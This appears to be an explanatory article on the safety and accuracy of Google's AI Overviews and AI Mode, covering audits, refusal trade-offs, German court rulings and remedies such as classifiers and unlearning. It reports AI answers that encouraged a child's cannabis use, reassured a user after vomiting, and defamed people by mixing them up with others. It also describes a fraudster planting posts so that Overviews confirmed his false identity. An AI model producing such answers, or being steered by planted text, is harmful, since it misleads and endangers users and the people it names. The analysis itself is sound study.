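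Google replied that the institute had used "a narrow set of ambiguous and contrived queries" that don't reflect how people search (McNeal, 2026, *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe*). It also said it couldn't reproduce many of the answers.

The first objection is fair if someone reads the 58% as a rate for ordinary searches, because few people type a confession into a search box and the testers planned theirs. But a safety test has to use rare and serious cases. Such prompts may also be getting more common, since every AI Overview has had a box underneath since May 2026 where readers can continue in AI Mode.

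The second objection is weaker. In the institute's history test, 43% of repeated queries got answers that differed in important ways, so failing to reproduce one answer proves little. Google had also told the institute that it had made changes to address some of the prompts. The institute gets part of its funding from makers of the products it assesses, though it says they have no influence over its findings.

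### What Google's SafeSearch filter can't govern

Most of the failures in this test were unrelated to the explicit pages that Google's SafeSearch filter hides, although a parent who turns the filter on might reasonably expect it to make answers safer too.

A document filter could not have removed the sentence congratulating an 11-year-old on smoking cannabis, because the model wrote it in reply to what the tester had just typed. The pages behind the answer about vomiting may have been sound medical advice for somebody with a stomach bug. The model was wrong to apply that advice to this user, but a document filter would not catch the mistake because it checks pages without knowing who will read them or why.

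A broader filter could still have helped in some cases. For some prompts, AI Mode returned only a list of links. For one sign of suicidal thoughts, the links included forums where people discuss suicide. An operator can rank such pages lower for these searches. The deepfake answers cited video tutorials. An operator could also keep these out of the model's input, although the model might then answer from what it learned in training.

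The institute never ran its test with the filter off, so the test doesn't measure the filter's effect. It does show that generated answers can be harmful even when a document filter is working, much as one would expect from the laboratory tests with retrieval.

### Withholding the answer

Google told McNeal that its AI features generate an answer only when the company is confident in it. The decision whether to show an answer is far more stable than the answer's text. When Xu and colleagues ran the same query on different days, Google made the same choice about showing an overview 96% of the time. Because most queries get no overview, the choices would have matched about 76% of the time by chance. When an overview appeared both times, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases.

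Across the 19 topics, Xu and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how often overviews appeared and how well their sources supported them, so topics where overviews were withheld more often didn't clearly have better-supported ones.

Withholding an answer leaves the reader with a list of links, so safety depends on document filtering again. That can be the best outcome. Common Sense Media considers the fixed crisis box in Google's ordinary results safer than anything a model might write. But its testers sometimes got a hotline, sometimes only links and sometimes nothing. When they wrote that somebody had shared intimate images of them, the AI Overview often gave only links, though it had readily explained how to make deepfakes.

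Refusing to answer a legitimate question is also a failure, but auditors disagree about how to count it. EBU guidance lists such refusals of news questions among the faults of AI assistants. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) combines false claims and non-responses in its "fail rate", while NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) leads with the rate of false claims alone. That rate nearly doubled over the year, while the combined rate fell.

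| Responses to false news claims | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Neither (mostly corrections) | 51% | 65% |
| Combined fail rate | 49% | 35% |

The combined fail rate fell by 14 points while the share of false answers almost doubled. The Decoder links the change to web search, since the chatbots stopped declining once they could look things up. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that developers had updated the chatbots to respond to more prompts. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%. The questions they used to decline may have been harder, so this rise doesn't show that search made the chatbots worse at questions they would have answered anyway.

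Which column is better depends on the harm. A reader might accept more false answers in return for more corrections on a question about a celebrity, but probably not on one about a vaccine. Companies have made different choices. In a Columbia University test from early 2025, Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered, while every other AI search tool was more likely to give a wrong answer than to indicate its limits, according to Fortune (2025).

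### Jokes, forum posts and planted biographies

Google relied heavily on withholding AI Overviews after their first major public failure. In May 2024, soon after the feature launched in the United States, users found overviews that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

Google explained that hardly anyone had written seriously about how many rocks to eat. The overview linked to a satirical article on the subject, which a geological software company had reposted on its website. The glue answer came from a joke on a discussion forum, so both answers were grounded in sources despite being absurd.

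Google's announced fixes included showing fewer overviews for nonsensical questions and for queries where they weren't proving helpful. Google also limited the use of satire, and of forum posts where they could lead to misleading advice. These measures change when the system answers and which documents it uses. Google didn't list retraining the model among the fixes, perhaps because the other changes were quicker.

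Two years later, the limits seem to have only partly worked. Xu and colleagues found that Overviews cite much less user-generated material than the ordinary results do. Facebook and Instagram are still among the Overviews' five most cited sites, though, and in Common Sense Media's test, 29% of citations came from user-generated sources. The false AI Overview about Jake Paul's fight, which appeared a year and a half after the fixes, also came from a satirical post.

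Deliberate deception is harder to filter out than a joke. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a case that the FBI made public in August 2026. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women they met through dating apps. The man presented himself on Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as an injured player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to court documents, his own posts led search engines and AI to "occasionally" confirm that he was a real 49ers player.

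He also appears to have shared a screenshot of one such AI Overview on Instagram, so the false answer became new evidence for the lie. The women had checked, as people are told to do. He may have written the posts to fool Google, as the headline implies, or he may only have noticed later that they did.

This looks like another data void. Few people besides the man himself had reason to write about his career, and his posts would have resembled a real athlete's, so a spam filter had little to detect. Training might help more than filtering. A model could learn to write that a man's own profile describes him as a player, or not to state someone's job unless the employer or a news outlet confirms it. Both approaches require the retrieval software to give the model the name of each page's author or publisher.

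State propaganda involves far more planted text. NPR describes networks of pro-Kremlin outlets, at least one of which has increased its output as propagandists use generative AI to write articles. The chatbots NPR tested still handled such stories well. One possible reason is that fact-checkers write about well-known propaganda, so a search finds rebuttals alongside the lie, whereas nobody publishes rebuttals of a stranger's dating profile.

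### Why outsiders can't find the cause

An auditor sees only the query and the answer, not what caused the answer. In the case of the reply that it is normal to feel better after vomiting, Google may have retrieved pages about stomach bugs. The system instructions may have asked for a reassuring tone, or post-training may have made the model too agreeable. A classifier meant to block such answers and trigger a crisis box may have failed to detect the risk. Any of these faults could produce the same answer, and each needs a different repair.

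AI Mode's results show that Google can build something safer than AI Overviews, but they don't establish Common Sense Media's claim that AI Overviews do worse because of "a design choice, not a technical limitation". The two features differ in how much of the conversation they use, and possibly in their models, instructions and classifiers. Google may also have less time and computing power to spend on a summary that appears automatically than on a conversation the user chose to start.

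Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Gemini 3 differs from Gemini 2 in more than its post-training, and Google could also have changed its retrieval between Oumi's two rounds. In NewsGuard's audits, the chatbots gained web search as they stopped refusing to answer, so nobody outside the companies can separate the effects of the two changes. Webb points out that Gemini may also read parts of pages that the links don't highlight, or pages that the overview doesn't cite, so a claim that looks invented could have a source that wasn't cited.

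Someone inside the company could find out by saving the pages retrieved for a failed query and running the old and new models on them, then keeping the model fixed and changing the pages, the instructions or the classifiers one at a time. Xu and colleagues ask Google for a data-sharing arrangement or a technical interface built for auditors. They also ask it to publish performance targets for each topic. Their audit took a lot of engineering and captured only 40 days of a system that keeps changing.

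## Can a false answer be taken down as a web page can?

A false answer usually can't be taken down as a web page can. A search engine can remove a page by its address and then confirm that the page is gone. A generated statement has no address, and a model can write it again in other words or in answer to another query. After a complaint, an operator can withhold generated answers about a name, which also hides true information, or check each answer before showing it, which still lets some false statements through.

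Even so, German courts have begun ordering Google not to repeat particular false statements.

### Removing a page and removing a sentence

Suppose a web page falsely claims that a publisher cheats its customers. The publisher can ask a search engine to remove the page.

1. The publisher sends the search engine the page's address.
2. Staff open the page and see the same text that the publisher saw.
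3. If they accept the complaint, they delete the address from the index and block it, so that the crawler doesn't add it again.
4. The publisher searches for the page and confirms that it has gone.

Like any document filter, the removal works for every query at once, though a copy at another address needs another complaint.

If an AI Overview contains the same claim, the publisher can send only a screenshot and the query. Xu and colleagues found that the wording of overviews hardly ever repeats, so staff who repeat the query will probably see a different text. They have no page to delete, and a single answer without the claim is weak evidence that a repair worked.

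This happened to two publishers in Munich (LG München I, 2026). On 20 January 2026, a search combined the name of one publisher's online shop with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete offered. The resulting AI Overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps and other dishonest practices. Six days later, the overview was worded differently and contained a new accusation, that the firm billed people for services after phone calls that never took place.

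The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers used its online form. On 10 February, the search still produced a text with similar main points. Google asked for more information on 24 February. Later overviews left out the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the firm with a dubious company.

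### True facts about somebody else

The publishers couldn't have solved the problem by getting a source removed. The first source the overviews cited was a law firm's article that warned about other companies and didn't mention the publishers. The overviews had connected the publishers to those companies.

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a German doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. In August, a colleague told him about a search for his name and "Freistellung" (release from duties). Google's AI Mode had replied that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits, but these details concerned another former professor.

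The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google answered that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September didn't help either, and similar texts appeared for other search terms. The regional court in Aachen then banned the false claims in an interim injunction, which is a fast, provisional order. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026) also reports the injunction.

In Canada, the musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an AI Overview confused him with a man of the same surname and falsely reported that he had been convicted of sexual offences. According to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, he found out after a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts. He is suing Google for $1.5 million, and no court had tested his allegations when the article appeared in June 2026.

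Mistakes like these are difficult to catch because every page the model reads may be accurate. A check that tests only whether a page supports "the professor was convicted" would pass the answer about the doctor. The check must also confirm that the page and the answer are about the same person, by comparing details such as the employer, the town and the dates. Some of those details may have matched in the doctor's case, since he too had recently left a university post.

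### What an operator can do after a complaint

**Removing the source** works when the source is false and the answer depends on it. It might have helped in the case of the man who posed as a 49ers player. In the two German cases, it would have hidden accurate pages from everyone, including people looking for the other professor or the companies in the law firm's warning. A narrower rule could keep a page out of the model's input only when the query contains the complainant's name. The page would stay in the ordinary results, but the model might still get the same facts from another page.

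**Blocking a name or query** is the most dependable remedy. Ordinary software can suppress the AI Overview whenever a query contains the doctor's name, and anyone can test the rule. But blocking only the query he reported would have missed the other search terms that brought up similar texts. A block on his name would miss misspellings and queries that describe him without naming him. A question such as "Which publishers use subscription traps?" could also lead the model to name an innocent firm that the query didn't mention. Blocking a name also removes correct answers and affects everyone else with the same name.

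**An output classifier** can check the finished answer for the false statement, whatever the query was. It has to classify by meaning, because a list of forbidden words would make obvious mistakes. A filter that blocked any text containing both the publisher's name and "scam" could also have blocked the later overviews that warned against the mix-up. To use invented figures, if the model makes the false statement in one answer in 1,000 and the classifier misses 2% of those, one answer in 50,000 will still contain it. The true rate could be higher if the classifier tends to miss the same unusual wordings that the model uses.

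**Further post-training** could use pairs of answers to the same query, based on the same pages, in which the chosen answer distinguishes the two professors and the rejected one treats them as one person. This would make the mix-up rarer but wouldn't rule it out. It is also a slow way to resolve a single complaint, and developers would have to include the examples again when they train the next model. Training on examples covering thousands of mix-ups between different people seems more worthwhile, because it could also protect people who haven't complained.

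**Editing or unlearning** tries to change what the model has stored. Model editing alters selected numbers inside the model so that it answers differently about one fact. Unlearning is further training that is meant to make it lose particular knowledge. A simple version reverses the loss used in supervised fine-tuning for the unwanted text and keeps the normal loss for other text:

loss = log P(unwanted text) − λ log P(text to keep)

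Training lowers this loss by making the unwanted text less probable, but the first term has no lower limit. It drops by 6.9 when the probability falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, and by another 6.9 when the probability falls to one in a billion. Training can therefore keep changing the model long after the text has become rare, which can damage other abilities. The second term, with weight λ, limits the damage, but most reliably for knowledge that its examples cover. Similarly, the first term may lower the probability of one sentence without lowering that of a paraphrase.

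A model can also appear to have lost something it still retains. For example, some of the old refusals returned in a compressed copy of Perplexity's R1 1776. This is only indirect evidence about unlearning, because Perplexity was trying to remove a tendency to refuse rather than a fact.

Unlearning would probably have been the wrong tool in both German cases. If the model generated the accusation from pages it had just retrieved, there was no false fact to remove from it. Making it forget the other professor's conviction would remove a true fact, which the next search would put back into its input. Unlearning makes more sense when a model repeats a falsehood from its training data without searching.

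### Whose statement is an AI answer?

German law gives search engines strong protection for the links they show. In a 2018 judgment that the Munich court summarises, the Federal Court of Justice held that it is unreasonable to expect a search engine to check in advance whether the pages it finds are lawful. It reasoned that the web would be unusable without search engines and that they have no contact with the people who write the pages. A search engine therefore has to act only after a specific complaint about a violation that is obvious at first glance.

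Vetrugno explains the legal categories behind this rule in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). A search engine that lists other people's pages is an "indirect interferer", with limited duties. Someone who makes the harmful statement is a "direct interferer" and is responsible for it from the start. Google argued that AI Overviews fall under indirect interference because they only display third parties' information.

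On 28 May 2026, the Munich court put them in the second. It gave several reasons.

- The overview answered the query in its own words and under its own headings, and added advice on what to do.
- It contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages, such as the connection between the publishers and the dubious companies.
- Only Google can influence the AI it offers and the algorithms behind it.
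- Google can compare an overview with the pages it draws on, without contacting their authors.
- People can use the web without AI Overviews, because the list of links already makes it navigable.

Google also argued that readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, where a publisher is liable for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. They added that the overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. This makes Google's argument hard to reconcile with how it promotes the feature.

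The court didn't need proof that Google was at fault, because German law doesn't require it for an order to stop. It banned eight claims about one publisher and seven about the other. For each breach, Google faces a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of its managers for up to six months. The judges rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a supposed link to a debt collector, which the publishers hadn't shown to be false. The other concerned an accusation that readers might infer but the overview hadn't made.

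Some of the banned claims may have had a source. Google submitted customer reviews that complained of undelivered subscriptions and unjustified reminders. The judges held that anonymous reviews don't prove a claim, and that Google had to prove claims this damaging. So a grounded answer can still break the law if the operator can't show that it is accurate.

Google told journalists that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). In June, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the case as on appeal and noted that no high-level court had been involved. No appeal ruling seems to have been published by early December.

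Other German courts have reached similar results on different grounds. In September 2025, the Hamburg regional court barred xAI from spreading a false statement that its chatbot Grok had posted about a German association (Hogan Lovells, *Campact v. XAI*). In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot had falsely said that its two doctors held specialist titles. That ruling isn't final either (Eckert, 2026, *Liability for AI*). The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, which could lead to that court's first ruling on the issue. However, the case concerns a clinic's advertising, not a search engine.

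In LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court ruled for Google four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that presented cheaper "scent twins" of its products. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the judges saw the answers as a search format because they largely matched the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of those results. The deciding question in this trademark case was whether Google had used the brand names in its own advertising, so the ruling doesn't contradict the Munich one. Still, both courts considered how far the AI text went beyond its sources. Training a model to stay close to its sources may therefore reduce the operator's legal risk as well as the model's errors.

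### What an order never to repeat a statement demands

Google told the Munich court that "machine learning" had revised the disputed text, so nobody could call it up any more and there was no longer a risk of repetition. The judges accepted that the overviews had changed, but said nobody could rule out the algorithms producing the statements again. This is consistent with the mathematics of post-training, which can make a statement very rare but not impossible.

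Google could have removed the risk in the legal sense by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty if the statements reappeared. But it would then have promised something it couldn't guarantee by training alone.

An operator can easily obey an order to remove a link by deleting the address. Suppose instead that the order covers a generated statement, and that training and an output classifier together reduce it to one answer in 50,000. If people search for the firm 10,000 times a year, the statement will still appear about once every five years on average. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than this, a tester would need about 150,000 answers in a row without the statement, equal to 15 years of searches.

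The order also covers the banned statements whatever query produces them. Google had complained that the publishers' request was too vague because it named no search terms. The judges replied that the overviews shown in the order defined the banned statements well enough. Google can't comply just by blocking "scam" searches, because the same text could appear in answer to another question.

An operator that takes such an order literally has a strong reason to show no generated answers about the firm and to screen other answers for the firm's name. That is probably safer for the operator than any amount of retraining. The threat of fines may be less severe than it looks, because German courts generally fine only culpable breaches. If one false answer in 50,000 got through, an operator with a sound checking system might have a defence, but an operator that had done nothing after the order would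 not.

### The law in the United States

American search engines have broader legal protection for links. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the provider of an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. The legal commentary *Large Libel Models* argues that this protects Google Search but probably not Google's AI answers, because the company's own system composes them. The Munich court drew much the same distinction.

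Wolf River, a solar company, is suing Google over an AI Overview for between $110 million and $210 million in damages, and its case could test the argument. In June 2026, techhelp.ca reported that the case had moved from a Minnesota state court to a federal one and that the allegations remained unproven. Unlike the Munich publishers, who asked for an order to stop, Wolf River is asking for money, so even a court that denied Google Section 230 protection would still have to decide whether Wolf River had proved defamation and how much harm it suffered.

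State legislatures may also limit what companies can argue. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and whether someone else shares the blame.

### Should companies be liable without fault?

Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for the harm a false answer causes even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The Munich case did not go that far, because it concerned an order to stop rather than damages.

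One argument for strict liability is that the victim often has nobody else to sue. The Munich judges made a similar point. The law firm had written nothing false about the publishers, so if Google weren't responsible for the overview, nobody would be. Another argument is that victims may not know about the answer until it has hurt them. The doctor learned of his supposed conviction from a colleague, and MacIsaac learned of his when a concert was cancelled. A rule that protects people only after they complain doesn't address the harm done before then.

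Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent errors. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) calls liability one of the most important ways for the public to demand accuracy. In one case the essay describes, Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for a discount its chatbot had promised because the bot was a separate legal entity, and the airline lost.

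The main argument against strict liability is that companies would withhold too much. Search Engine Journal's *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* predicts that AI search tools will become cautious and stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. A search company that must prove every accusation in court may decide not to warn someone who asks whether a business is a scam, even when the warning is true and badly needed.

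To see when this would be a problem, suppose an AI answer earns the operator 1 cent and is worth 5 cents to the reader, while a false accusation costs its victim €50,000.

| Chance of a false accusation | Expected harm per answer | Operator without liability | Operator under strict liability | Best for everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5 cents | Shows it | Shows it | Show it |
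| 1 in 1 million | 5 cents | Shows it | Withholds it | Show it |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 cents | Shows it | Withholds it | Withhold it |

Without liability, the operator shows even the answer in the last row, because somebody else bears the harm. Under strict liability, it withholds the answer in the middle row, because it would pay for all of the harm but receives only a sixth of the benefit. Which mistake costs more depends on how many answers fall into each row, and nobody outside the companies has that data. The 5 cents probably overstates what readers lose when the operator withholds an answer, because they still get the ordinary links.

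Google argued at the Munich hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges noted that it offered no evidence for this. They also left open whether a milder rule might apply, under which an operator would have to check an answer only after a complaint. This duty would cover more than obvious violations, unlike the duty for links, because the operator can compare the answer with its sources. The publishers had complained twice, so Google would have lost under that rule as well.

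The milder rule seems easier to reconcile with how the models work, because operators can investigate and repair an error, as it requires, but can't prevent every error in advance. Its weakness is that it doesn't prevent harm before the first complaint. Legislators could deal with that separately, for example by requiring operators to check before publication any answer that accuses a named person or firm of a crime. Such answers are a small share of all searches, so withholding the doubtful ones would have little effect on most readers.
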